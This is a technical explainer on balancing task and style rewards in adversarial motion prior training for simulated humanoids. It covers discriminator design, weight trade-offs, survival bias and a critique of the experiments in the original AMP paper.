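# Balancing task reward against learned style reward in humanoid control

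## Task reward, style reward and the sum of the two

Humanoid control is the study of how to make a body with two legs and two arms, simulated or robotic, carry out movements such as walking at a commanded speed, turning or kicking a ball. Much current work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. If the designer writes a reward that measures only how well the character does the task, then how the movement looks depends entirely on the physics of the body and the simulator.

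When forward speed is the only reward, the fastest gait that training finds may be lopsided or flailing, or it may depend on a flaw in the simulator. Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, wrote that runners produced by deep reinforcement learning "usually look nothing like a real runner". *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, reports the same problem and attributes the unnatural movement to the lack of any imitation signal.

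Such rewards often produce ugly movement, but not always. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations*, Wang, Bianco and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated sprinter with 136 muscle-tendon units without using any recordings. The reward was for speed, minus a penalty for forcing joints past their limits, plus a fixed bonus for staying within the rules of the event. In the original body model, several muscles produced implausibly large passive forces, and the sprinter learned to use them to correct hip rotation, whereas a real runner would coordinate muscles. A contact point under the heel also gave unrealistic leverage. After the researchers corrected both faults, the sprinter covered 100 metres in around 10 seconds, with hip and knee angles close to those measured on an international-level athlete. Its hurdling was still clumsy, and the researchers limit their claim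 to maximum-effort tasks in which progress earns reward at every step. Recordings are therefore unnecessary where someone has calibrated the body model this carefully, but that would be difficult to do for every character and robot.

If training rewards only resemblance to recordings, the reward does not depend on commands such as "walk to the left at 2 metres per second", so a character that walks naturally in the wrong direction loses nothing. The character may also fail to imitate the recordings faithfully. In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) report that a character trained on resemblance alone to copy a front flip learned to shuffle forwards instead, which kept it from falling.

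Their method, the adversarial motion prior (AMP), adds the two kinds of reward together at every time step:

$$r = w^G r^G + w^S r^S$$

Here $r^G$ is the task reward, for what the character should do, and $r^S$ is the style reward, for how it should move. The coefficients $w^G$ and $w^S$ are the nominal weights, meaning the values written in the paper or configuration file. Peng and colleagues set both to 0.5. Setting $w^S$ to zero gives a task-only policy. The sum is still in use five years later. *DAMP* (2026), on humanoid walking, has the same two terms with different symbols, and *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) weights the task reward at 0.9 and the style reward at 0.1.

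### From reward to behaviour

The policy is the network that maps what the character senses to its next action. In AMP, it receives the position, rotation and velocity of each body part, and a goal, such as a direction and speed. Thirty times a second, it outputs a probability distribution over target positions for the joints. The program draws targets from this distribution, and simple controllers turn them into forces. Because the targets are drawn at random, the character keeps trying slight variations on what it already does.

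Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the character, ending at a fall or a time limit). The sum is usually discounted, so a reward $k$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ of its value, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. Peng and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ when there was a task, so at 30 steps a second, a reward one second away keeps about 74% of its value. They used 0.95 for copying a single clip without a task, which leaves about 21%.

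A single action's contribution to the return is hard to see, since dozens of later actions also affect it. A second network, the critic, therefore predicts the future return from each state. The advantage is how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. In its simplest form, with $V$ for the critic's prediction, $s$ for the present state and $s'$ for the next one, the estimate is

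$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

AMP blends such differences over many successive steps, which makes the estimate depend less on the critic's errors but also makes it noisier.

The update usually comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable, and it limits how far one update can go. For each action, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old. Once that ratio rises above $1+\epsilon$ for a good action or falls below $1-\epsilon$ for a bad one, moving it further does not improve the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the best result, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\epsilon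 = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no limit or penalty. AMP uses a much smaller $\epsilon$ of 0.02. Peng (2025), in *MimicKit*, an open-source framework for motion imitation, calls PPO the most commonly used reinforcement-learning algorithm for motion control.

### The discriminator and the style reward

A task reward is fairly easy to write. For a character that should move in direction $d^*$ at speed $v^*$, Peng and colleagues used

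$$r^G = \exp\left(-0.25\,(v^* - d^* \cdot v)^2\right)$$

where $v$ is the velocity of the character's centre of mass. The reward is 1 when the speed along the commanded direction is exactly right and falls towards 0 as the error grows. Nobody has a comparable formula for natural movement. Penalties on effort or asymmetry help with some gaits, but a penalty on asymmetry is plainly wrong for hopping on one leg, and the balance between such terms may need fresh tuning for every task.

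DeepMimic, an older method from 2018, tracks a recording by rewarding the character for matching its pose at each moment. Peng calls the method general and reliable, but the resulting policies stay close to their recording and adapt poorly to new tasks. AMP scores how closely the character's movement resembles the whole set of recordings, without aligning it to any one of them. The policy can therefore combine and alter movements, but it is also more likely to settle on poor solutions, like the front flip that became a shuffle.

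AMP builds on the method that Ho and Ermon (2016) proposed in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. In that method, a network called a discriminator learns to tell examples of expert behaviour from a policy's behaviour, and the policy is trained to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Peng and colleagues gave the discriminator pairs of consecutive states instead of states and actions, because motion recordings do not contain the actor's muscle commands. They also added the task reward.

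From each of the two states in a pair, the AMP discriminator receives these features:

- the linear and angular velocity of the root, meaning the pelvis
- the rotation of each joint
- the velocity of each joint
- the three-dimensional positions of the end-effectors, such as hands and feet

The root's velocities and the end-effector positions are in the character's own frame of reference, so walking north and walking east look the same. The two states are one thirtieth of a second apart, so the score covers a very short piece of movement. A whole stride gets a good total only if many of these pieces score well.

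The output is a single number $D$. Training pushes it towards +1 for pairs from the recordings and −1 for pairs from the policy, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{rec}}\left[(D-1)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{pol}}\left[(D+1)^2\right] + \frac{w^{gp}}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rec}}\left[\lVert\nabla D\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over recorded pairs (rec) or policy pairs (pol). The two squared errors come from Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, a paper on generating images. With the loss function that was standard before it, the learning signal could almost vanish for samples that the discriminator classed as real but that were still far from the real data. A squared error keeps growing with distance, so the signal survives.

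The third term, the gradient penalty, penalises steep changes in the score at the recorded examples, where $\nabla D$ measures how sharply the score changes with small changes in the input features. Without the penalty, the score may still slope upwards at a recorded human movement, and the policy can then score higher by moving away from the data. Peng and colleagues set the coefficient $w^{gp}$ to 10 and found the penalty to be the most vital of the components they tested.

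The score then becomes a reward between 0 and 1:

$$r^S = \max\left[0,\ 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\right]$$

Mao and colleagues also derived the score that an ideal discriminator would give. If a pair of states occurs with density $p_d$ in the recordings and $p_g$ in the policy's motion, then with labels of +1 and −1 the ideal score is $(p_d - p_g)/(p_d + p_g)$. Each value of $D$ therefore corresponds to a particular ratio of the two densities, although the gradient penalty shifts the scores somewhat in practice.

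| Score $D$ | How often the pair occurs, ideally | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only in the recordings | 1 |
| 0.5 | three times as often in the recordings | 0.9375 |
| 0 | equally often in both | 0.75 |
| −0.5 | three times as often in the policy's motion | 0.4375 |
| −1 | only in the policy's motion | 0 |

The row for $D = 0$ applies to a policy that reproduces the recordings perfectly. The discriminator could not tell its motion from the recordings, so every score would be 0 and the character would earn 0.75 per step. Against an ideal discriminator, the style reward simplifies to $1 - q^2$, where $q = p_g/(p_d + p_g)$ is the policy's share, and no policy can average more than 0.75. Individual steps can earn more, and so can a policy whose discriminator has not yet adapted to it. But the task reward can in principle reach 1 on every step, so equal coefficients do not guarantee equal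 influence. A reward's effective weight, meaning its actual influence on training, depends on its coefficient, its range and how much it differs between behaviours.

The style reward also changes during training because the discriminator keeps learning. The same stride can earn a high reward early on, when most of the policy's motion is worse, and a lower one after the discriminator has learned to detect the stride's remaining faults.

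### The training loop

Each pass of AMP's training loop runs as follows.

1. The current policy moves the character in simulation until the program has gathered 4,096 time steps, a little over two minutes of movement. Episodes start from poses drawn at random from the recordings, and on most tasks an episode ends as soon as anything except a foot touches the ground. The program stores the task reward for each step.
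2. The discriminator scores every pair of consecutive states, and the formula above turns each score into a style reward.
3. The program multiplies the two rewards by their weights, adds them, and records the sum as the reward for that step.
4. The discriminator learns from batches of 256 pairs from the recordings and 256 from the policy. The policy's pairs come from a store that also holds motion from earlier passes, so that the discriminator does not fit itself too closely to the latest batch.
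5. The critic and the policy learn from the recorded sums, the policy through PPO.

The loop then repeats with the updated policy and discriminator. Step 5 uses the rewards recorded in step 3, so the discriminator's latest update affects the policy only on the next pass. Peng and colleagues needed 100 to 300 million time steps per policy, or roughly 24,000 to 73,000 passes at 4,096 steps each.

### One time step in numbers

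Suppose the command is 3 metres per second straight ahead and the character is moving in that direction at 1.57. The error is 1.43, and the task reward is $\exp(-0.25 \times 1.43^2)$, or about 0.6. Suppose also that the discriminator cannot tell this piece of movement from a recording and gives it a score of 0, so that the style reward is 0.75. With equal weights,

$$r = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.3 + 0.375 = 0.675$$

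If the critic predicts a future return of 60.0 before the action and 60.2 after it, the one-step advantage is $0.675 + 0.99 \times 60.2 - 60.0$, or about 0.27. The action turned out better than expected, so PPO makes it slightly more probable. The two predictions are invented, but they are possible when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the return cannot exceed 100.

By this point the two rewards have been combined into one number. A task reward of 0.75 and a style reward of 0.6 would also have produced 0.675 and led to the same update.

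If only the command changes, from 3 metres per second to 5, the top of the range that Peng and colleagues used, the task reward for the same movement drops from 0.6 to about 0.05. The style reward stays at 0.75 because the discriminator's input features have not changed. They include the speed of the pelvis but not the commanded speed or the position of a target or ball. Only the policy and the critic receive the goal. A relaxed walk therefore earns full credit for style even when the command is to sprint, and the total only falls to about 0.40.

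Peng and colleagues left the goal out so that recordings would need no task labels and the same clips could supply the style for many tasks. This causes problems when the motion data is misaligned, meaning that the recordings do not show movements suited to the task, the terrain or the robot's body. If every clip shows walking, the discriminator learns to give running a low score, even when running is the only way to obey the command.

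The discriminator does get some information about the task, because the policy's half of its training data comes from a character practising one particular task. According to the paper, this may tie the learned prior to that task and make it harder to reuse elsewhere. The discriminator still does not receive the command in force at a given step, so only the task reward penalises a natural movement at the wrong speed.

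## Why a change of weight can switch the behaviour

Doubling both weights doubles every policy's return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the best policy depends only on the ratio of the weights. Their absolute size can still affect how well training runs, because it changes the scale of the returns the critic has to predict. From here on, the weights add up to 1, with $w$ for the task and $1-w$ for style, so AMP's equal weights correspond to $w = 0.5$.

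Researchers call this way of combining objectives linear scalarisation. It is convenient mainly because, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains, the weighted sum of two returns equals the return of the weighted sum of the rewards. A program can therefore add the rewards at every step, as AMP does, and use the sum with any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. However, a small change in $w$ can make a completely different behaviour the best one.

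### Three behaviours and one weight

In this example with invented numbers, a simulated humanoid is told to move at 2.75 metres per second and has only three options. It can lunge forward at almost the commanded speed, but the lunge looks like nothing in the recordings. It can walk naturally at about 1.8 metres per second. Or it can stand still, which looks very natural because the actors often paused between takes. Under AMP's formula for the speed reward, standing still earns $\exp(-0.25 \times 2.75^2)$, or about 0.15 per step.

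| Behaviour | Task | Style | Total at $w=0.2$ | Total at $w=0.5$ | Total at $w=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunge | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Natural walk | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Standing | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

The style scores are calculated as if the discriminator were fixed, so standing can score above the average of 0.75 that an ideal, fully adapted discriminator would allow.

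Each total is a straight line in $w$: $0.05 + 0.90w$ for the lunge, $0.70 + 0.10w$ for the walk and $0.95 - 0.80w$ for standing. The best behaviour at a given $w$ is the one whose line is highest. Standing is best below about 0.28, the walk from there to about 0.81, and the lunge above that.

Raising $w$ from 0.3 to 0.8 therefore does not change which behaviour is best, but raising it from 0.27 to 0.29 does, and the best behaviour's task reward goes from 0.15 to 0.80. The highest total reward barely changes, from 0.734 to 0.729, because the two behaviours have almost equal totals at these weights. Someone who watched only the total reward could miss the switch.

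A real character has a continuous range of gaits, and the best one may also shift gradually as the weight changes. Abrupt switches happen where the behaviours in between score badly. For instance, a motion halfway between standing and lunging may be a fall.

Two behaviours tie when

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{\text{style gained}}{\text{task reward lost}}$$

Going from the lunge to the walk gains 0.65 in style reward and loses 0.15 in task reward. The ratio is 4.33, which corresponds to $w = 0.81$. The formula uses only the differences between behaviours, which is one reason the effective weight can be far from the nominal one.

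*Task-Centric Policy Optimization from Misaligned Motion Priors* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a style reward of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \sigma(D))$, where $\sigma$ maps the discriminator's score to the range from 0 to 1, so the reward always lies between 0.5 and 1. If the three style scores above were rescaled linearly to that range, every difference in style would halve. The walk would then be the best behaviour for $w$ between 0.16 and 0.68, instead of between 0.28 and 0.81. At $w = 0.75$, the best behaviour would change from the walk to the lunge, even though the nominal weight and the movements were the same.

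Misaligned motion data also moves the switch points. Suppose the recordings come from actors with much longer legs than the robot's, and the discriminator gives the robot's walk only 0.35 for style. If the other two scores stay the same, the walk wins only at weights between 0.48 and 0.67. AMP's equal weights would still be just inside this range. A weight of 0.4, which used to produce a walk, would now produce standing, and 0.7 would produce the lunge.

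### When no weight selects the walk

If the walk's style score falls further, to 0.20, the walk is never the best option. Standing is best up to about $w = 0.53$, and the lunge is best above it. At 0.53, standing and the lunge both total about 0.526, while the walk totals about 0.518. A designer who tries 0.52 and then 0.54 sees the character go from standing still to lunging, and no weight in between will produce a walk.

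The walk is still a useful compromise, with far more task reward than standing and four times the style score of the lunge. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. None of the three policies dominates another, so all three belong to the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

A weighted sum can select only some of the policies on the Pareto front. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the convex hull as the policies that maximise the weighted sum for some choice of weights. On a graph of style against task reward, the line from standing to the lunge passes through a style score of about 0.22 at the walk's task reward of 0.80. If the walk's style score is 0.70 or 0.35, it lies above this line and on the hull. At 0.20 it lies below the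 line and off the hull, though still on the Pareto front.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives a similar example about mining. One site yields only the first mineral, another yields only the second, and a third yields both but less in total. The owner may reasonably prefer the third site because it satisfies more clients, but a weighted sum cannot express that preference because no pair of prices makes the third site the most valuable.

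In theory, random mixing changes this result. Suppose the program chooses randomly before each episode, so that the character lunges in 81.25% of episodes and stands still in the rest. Its average task reward is then 0.80, the same as the walk's, and its average style reward is about 0.22, slightly better than the walk's 0.20. If such mixtures count as policies, this one dominates the walk, which is then no longer on the Pareto front.

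According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), the average rewards that stochastic policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents, so linear weights can find every Pareto-optimal policy. If only deterministic policies are allowed, linear weights can miss some of the Pareto-optimal ones.

The mathematical repair is of little use for a humanoid. Nobody who wants a walking robot would accept one that lunges four times out of five and otherwise stands still, whatever its average rewards. The weight also cannot control the proportions of the mixture. At the one value of $w$ where standing and lunging score equally, every mixture of them gets the same score, and at any other value one of the two scores highest. The randomness in a typical AMP policy does not provide such a mixture either, since it produces only slight variations on one behaviour.

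A nonlinear formula can select the compromise directly. The Tchebycheff function, one of the alternatives in the survey, scores a policy mainly by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With equal weights and an ideal of 1 on both rewards, the largest shortfalls, before weighting, are 0.95 for the lunge, 0.85 for standing and 0.80 for the walk. If mixtures are ruled out, the function selects the walk even with a style score of 0.20. But the program has to apply the function to whole-episode totals. Applying it to each step and adding the results gives a different answer, so standard algorithms, which rely on adding rewards step by step, no longer fit the problem.

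### Why training can stop at standing

With the original scores, including 0.70 for the walk's style, the walk is the best of the three at equal weights, earning 0.75 per step against 0.55 for standing. Training may still settle on standing, because a character that has only begun learning to walk soon falls over.

With a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, a character that collects $r$ per step for $n$ steps and then falls has a return of

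$$r\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

Standing indefinitely earns $0.55/0.01$, or 55. A walk that ends in a fall after 50 steps earns about 30, although each of its steps is worth more. To overtake standing, the walk has to last about 132 steps, or 4.4 seconds at AMP's 30 steps per second. This assumes that the early walk already earns the full 0.75 per step. A clumsier walk that earns 0.60 per step needs 248 steps, and one that earns less than 0.55 never catches up.

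Suppose the character has learned to stand and the critic predicts a return of about 55. Random variation then makes it take a few steps and fall, for a return of 30. The advantages of those actions are mostly negative, so PPO makes them less probable. A skilled walk would return 75, but the character has never produced one, and each small change in that direction lowers the return. Standing is therefore a local optimum, a policy better than its close variants but not the best overall. A similar effect may explain why the front flip in AMP became a shuffle.

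The weight affects this trap as well as the optimum. At $w = 0.8$, standing earns only 0.31 per step, and the walk needs to last 51 steps to earn more than standing. But the lunge earns 0.77, almost as much as the walk's 0.78, so a designer who raises the task weight to get the character moving nearly makes the lunge optimal. A lower discount factor also shortens the required walk, to 26 steps at $\gamma = 0.95$ and equal weights, because rewards lost after a fall count for less.

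Falling loses so much reward here because both rewards are positive at almost every moment and stop when the episode ends. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied this effect in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, for imitation learning without a task reward. Many implementations assign zero reward, often implicitly, to everything after an episode ends. If the imitation reward is never negative, the policy benefits from staying in the episode, whatever the discriminator has learned. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias.

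Kostrikov and colleagues isolated the effect on the Hopper, a simulated one-legged body that must hop forwards without falling. They used the reward $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's output, between 0 and 1, but they left the discriminator untrained, so $D$ was 0.5 for every movement. Every step therefore earned the same positive reward, and the program had no information about the expert. The Hopper still reached about a third of the expert's return and did better than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good result on a balancing task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about style.

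The bias does harm when the task should end quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues analysed an example in which the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A policy can instead go back from the second state to the first and repeat the opening move before finishing. Even if the discriminator gives no reward for the step back, the detour collects the reward for the opening move twice. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route has the higher return only if the reward for the opening move is less than about 2% of the reward for the final move. With an ideal discriminator it is about 63%, so the detour has the higher return. In a simulated robot-arm experiment, the same positive reward failed completely even with 600 expert demonstrations.

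Making every reward negative produces the opposite problem, termination bias, because an agent can then reduce its total penalty by ending the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues had the discriminator also learn a reward for the time after the episode ends, and with this change the arm learned to imitate the demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* argues that this does not handle tasks with several possible endings, only some of which count as success. For example, an episode can end with a fall or with a completed task.

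The three-behaviour example shows how much the ranking of behaviours depends on the reward's zero point. If the designer subtracts 0.55 from every step's reward, standing has a return of 0 and the 50-step walk has a return of about 8. Learning to walk now raises the return from the start, although the difference between the two behaviours is still 0.20 per step. If the designer subtracts 0.80 instead, the reward is negative at every step of all three behaviours, and the character does best by falling over at once. The zero point matters only because the character can end the episode; in episodes of fixed length, neither subtraction would change the ranking.

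Experiments on locomotion without recordings fit this account. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), the standard reward included a fixed bonus for every step without a fall, and the search found policies that stood still for a thousand steps, which the paper describes as likely local optima. The researchers subtracted the bonus during training and kept it in the final evaluation. They suggest that the bonus was there because a policy with random actions keeps moving anyway and may need more encouragement to stay upright. PPO trains policies of this kind, so AMP may be less prone to standing still than their deterministic policies were. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) report that policies stand still when the bonus is too large and fall forward when it is too small.

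AMP has one further protection because its discriminator keeps learning. Suppose the recordings are one-fifth standing and four-fifths walking. If a character only stands, standing is five times as frequent as in the recordings, and an ideal discriminator would cut its style reward to about 0.31. A character that only walks would earn about 0.69. The reward for standing may therefore fall during training until walking becomes worth trying. How far it falls in practice depends on how quickly the discriminator adapts and how strongly the gradient penalty restrains it.

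### A theorem about misaligned data

Zheng and colleagues, who also trained a humanoid with increasingly unsuitable recordings, make a stronger claim about fixed weights. A policy is task-optimal if no other policy has a higher task return. Their Theorem 3.7 states that if the motion of every task-optimal policy differs from the recordings by at least some fixed amount $\delta$, then for any fixed $w$ strictly between 0 and 1, no policy that maximises the weighted sum is task-optimal.

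The three-behaviour example contradicts this. The assumption holds there, because the lunge is the only task-optimal behaviour and its style score of 0.05 puts it far from the recordings. Yet the lunge maximises the weighted sum for every $w$ above 0.81. Allowing random mixtures does not change this, because a mixture's total is an average of its parts' totals and cannot exceed the highest of them.

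The proof compares a task-optimal policy with one that has better style but may do worse on the task. According to the proof, the second policy has a higher total reward "for sufficiently large improvement" in style, but the assumption doesn't guarantee an improvement that large. Of the possible switches from the lunge, the switch to the walk gains the most style per unit of lost task reward, and above a weight of 0.81 even that gain is too small. The assumption also doesn't guarantee that a policy with better style exists. If the robot's body rules out every movement closer to the recordings, the task-optimal policy may also have the best available style, and then it is optimal at every weight.

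The counterexample does not depend on having only three behaviours. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the return is linear in the frequencies with which a policy visits each combination of state and action. Finding the best policy is then a linear program, which maximises a linear function over a region with flat sides and corners. If the discriminator is fixed, the style return is also linear in these frequencies.

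Moving away from the task-optimal policies in such a region reduces task return at or above some minimum rate, while style return can rise only at a limited rate. A small enough style weight therefore never makes the move worthwhile. Optimisation theory calls this effect exact regularisation. *Average-case thresholds for exact regularization of linear programs* (Friedlander, Kubal and colleagues, 2025) describes how adding a sufficiently small extra term to a linear program can leave its solutions among those of the original problem.

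That result has limited practical use because, as Friedlander and colleagues point out, the threshold depends on the shape of the problem and nobody can determine it without first solving the original problem. In one family of random problems they analyse, the average threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. On a problem as large as humanoid control, a style weight small enough to preserve exact task-optimality might have almost no influence on the movement.

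Exact regularisation also fails for some extra terms. Friedlander and colleagues give the example of entropy, whose slope becomes infinite at the corners of the region, so even a tiny weight moves the solution. Some measures of the distance between two distributions of movement, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, have the same property. With such a measure, the theorem's conclusion can hold even in a finite problem. AMP's style reward against an ideal discriminator lacks this property, because the slope of its average with respect to the policy's frequencies stays between 0 and 1.

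The claim does hold under smoothness conditions that fit many continuous movements better than a list of three behaviours does. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy network's adjustable numbers. Suppose that

- the task return and the style return both change smoothly with $\theta$,
- every task-optimal setting lies in the interior of the allowed range, so the task return has a slope of zero there, and
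- the style return has a slope other than zero at each of those settings.

A small step of size $\eta$ from a task-optimal setting towards better style raises the style return roughly in proportion to $\eta$, but lowers the task return at most in proportion to $\eta^2$. For any $w$ below 1, a small enough step therefore increases the weighted sum, so no task-optimal setting can maximise it.

Zheng and colleagues provide most of what this argument needs. One of their lemmas shows that the slope of the weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes, and a later assumption requires both slopes to change smoothly. But Theorem 3.7 does not use that assumption, and misalignment alone does not guarantee the third condition, because a task-optimal gait can be far from the recordings and still score higher on style than all its close variants. The style slope there is then zero. Falls and foot contacts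 can also make the returns change abruptly, though the policy's randomness partly smooths these changes.

Even where the conclusion holds, the loss of task reward may be small. Let $x$ be an adjustment to stride length, with a task reward of $1 - x^2$ and a style reward of $1 - (x-1)^2$. Task reward is highest at $x = 0$ and style reward at $x = 1$. With weight $w$ on the task and $1 - w$ on style, the weighted sum is highest at $x = 1 - w$, which is never task-optimal for $w$ below 1. At $w = 0.9$ the task reward is still 0.99, though the style reward is only 0.19. At $w = 0.5$ both are 0.75. In this example the best stride changes smoothly with the weight, so a designer can choose any stride between the two optima.

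A more general limit follows from the definition of the optimum. Let $T^*$ and $S^*$ be the average task and style rewards of a task-optimal policy, and $T$ and $S$ those of the policy that maximises the weighted sum. For episodes of equal length,

$$T^* - T \le \frac{1-w}{w}\,(S - S^*)$$

With style rewards between 0 and 1, the loss of task reward at $w = 0.9$ cannot exceed about 0.11 per step, however unsuitable the recordings are. At equal weights the limit is 1, so the inequality allows any loss. The inequality applies only to the best policy for the weighted sum. In the three-behaviour example, a training run that stops at standing earns 0.80 less task reward per step than the lunge.

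## The 2021 animation experiments with equal weights

The AMP paper is about computer animation, and all of its characters are simulated. The main one is a humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom, or independent ways its body can move. Peng and colleagues gave it six tasks: follow a commanded direction and speed, reach a location, dribble a football, walk up to a target and punch it, run an obstacle course, and cross stepping stones. They used the same equal weights for every task, and also for a Tyrannosaurus with 59 degrees of freedom.

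For each combination of task and recordings, the researchers trained three policies from different random seeds and ran 32 test episodes with each. They report the normalised task return, which excludes the style reward and ranges from 0, the lowest possible return in an episode, to 1, the highest.

The paper reports no experiments with a second pair of weights, in either the main text or the appendices. It gives no reason, but training time may have been one. Training one policy took about 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores. In *Advancing Research in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2021), an interview with SIGGRAPH, the graphics conference where the paper appeared, Peng said that a typical model took about a week and that this slowed the work considerably. Testing five weights with three seeds each on one task would have required 15 such runs.

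The paper therefore cannot show at what weight a behaviour switches. But in one set of experiments the researchers kept the task and weights constant and changed only the recordings, which tests how the recordings affect the balance.

### Walking data, running data and both

In the heading task, the character has to move in a commanded direction at a commanded speed between 1 and 5 metres per second. Peng and colleagues trained policies on this task with three sets of recordings:

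| Recordings | Length | Clips | Actors | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed locomotion | 434.1 s | 56 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Running only | 204.4 s | 47 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Walking only | 229.6 s | 9 | 5 | 0.46 |

The walking and running sets add up to the same number of clips and actors as the mixed set, and almost exactly the same length. The mixed set therefore appears to combine the other two, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

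With the mixed recordings, the character walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran as the commanded speed approached 4.5. It also leaned into turns and slowed down before large changes of direction. With walking data alone, it never ran and could not reach the higher commanded speeds. The policies trained on running data could not slow down enough to match the lower ones.

A return of 0.46 is poor. If the commanded speeds are spread evenly over the range, a character that ignored them and always moved in the right direction at 1.1 metres per second would earn about 0.47. The body could move faster, since the same humanoid ran when the recordings included running. The amount of data is also an unlikely explanation, because the character learned a zombie walk from a single 18-second clip.

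The walking-only policy neglected part of its task because of how the recordings affected the style reward, not because of any change in the weights. Suppose the character walks at 1.5 metres per second when the command is 3. Its task reward is about 0.57, and running at the commanded speed would raise that to 1, a gain of 0.43. If walking gets a style reward of 0.75, then at equal weights running is better only if its style reward stays above 0.32. A discriminator trained only on walking may well score running lower than that.

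This explanation is no longer sufficient at a command of 5 metres per second. The policy kept walking, although walking earned only about 0.05 in task reward and a run that matched the command exactly would have earned 0.95 more. Even with no style reward, that run would have had the higher total, 0.50 against 0.40.

The likely reason is that training changes the policy in small steps. Speeding up from 1.5 to 2 metres per second raises the task reward by only about 0.06, because the formula is nearly flat so far from the commanded speed. If the faster gait lowers the style reward by more than 0.06, the total reward falls, and the policy never gets close to a run, which would raise the total. Since episodes start from recorded poses, a character with walking data also never started one in the middle of a run. It therefore lacked both practice at running and style reward for it, and the experiment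 cannot separate the two effects.

With a task weight of 0.9, the same small increase in speed would be worthwhile unless it reduced the style reward by more than about 0.5. A heavier task weight might therefore have made the walking-only character run, though perhaps not gracefully. A test of this is the most obvious experiment missing from the paper.

The problem also occurs outside AMP. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains a walking controller for the Atlas R1 robot from human motion, discusses policies that learn from a teacher policy. It reports that keeping such a policy strictly within what the recordings cover restricts the commands it can follow.

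The last appendix of the AMP paper has a second example of neglect, on a task where the character must walk and wave at the same time. When trained on walking recordings alone, the character largely ignored the waving and had a return of 0.306 for that part. When trained on waving recordings alone, it shuffled clumsily. Because raising a hand is much easier than learning to run, a lack of practice is a less convincing explanation for the ignored waving, and a low style score for a raised hand is a more convincing one.

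### Why the zombie's 0.94 is not the best result

The highest return on the heading task, 0.94, came from the zombie recordings, and stealthy walking gave 0.89. Peng and colleagues fixed the commanded speed at 1 metre per second for the slow styles, which makes the task far easier to score well on. The zombie result therefore does not show that this character follows commands better than one trained on seven minutes of varied human locomotion.

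Under the speed formula, a character that stands still when the command is 1 metre per second receives a reward of $\exp(-0.25)$, or about 0.78. When the commands are spread evenly from 1 to 5 metres per second, standing still earns about 0.21 on average. The last column below rescales each return so that standing still counts as 0 and matching the commanded speed exactly counts as 1.

| Recordings | Commanded speed | Task return | Return for standing still | Rescaled |
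|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed locomotion | 1–5 m/s | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Zombie | 1 m/s | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Running only | 1–5 m/s | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Stealthy | 1 m/s | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Walking only | 1–5 m/s | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The mixed recordings rank first after this rough rescaling. A zombie character that moved steadily at half the commanded speed would also earn 0.94. The real character probably lost some of its reward while turning instead, but the average return doesn't show which happened. A high task return is therefore weak evidence that the character follows a slow command.

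Two other tasks allow a fairer comparison of the zombie style with ordinary locomotion. The return for reaching a target location was 0.63 with the mixed recordings and 0.50 with the zombie ones. For dribbling, it was 0.78 and 0.60. The weights were again the same, so the choice of style reduced the task return by between a fifth and a quarter. A drop is expected because the zombie gait covers ground slowly, and a designer who wants that style may accept the lower return.

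The obstacle course had the lowest return in the paper, 0.27, with a spread of 0.10. The character had to keep up a target speed across gaps, steps and overhead barriers, using a height profile of the ground ahead and only 22 seconds of recorded running, leaping and rolling. It learned to leap over the gaps and roll under the barriers without being told which movement to use where. A character that falls early forfeits the reward for the rest of the episode, and one that gets through slowly also loses reward, so a return of 0.27 does not mean that it completed 27% of its attempts.

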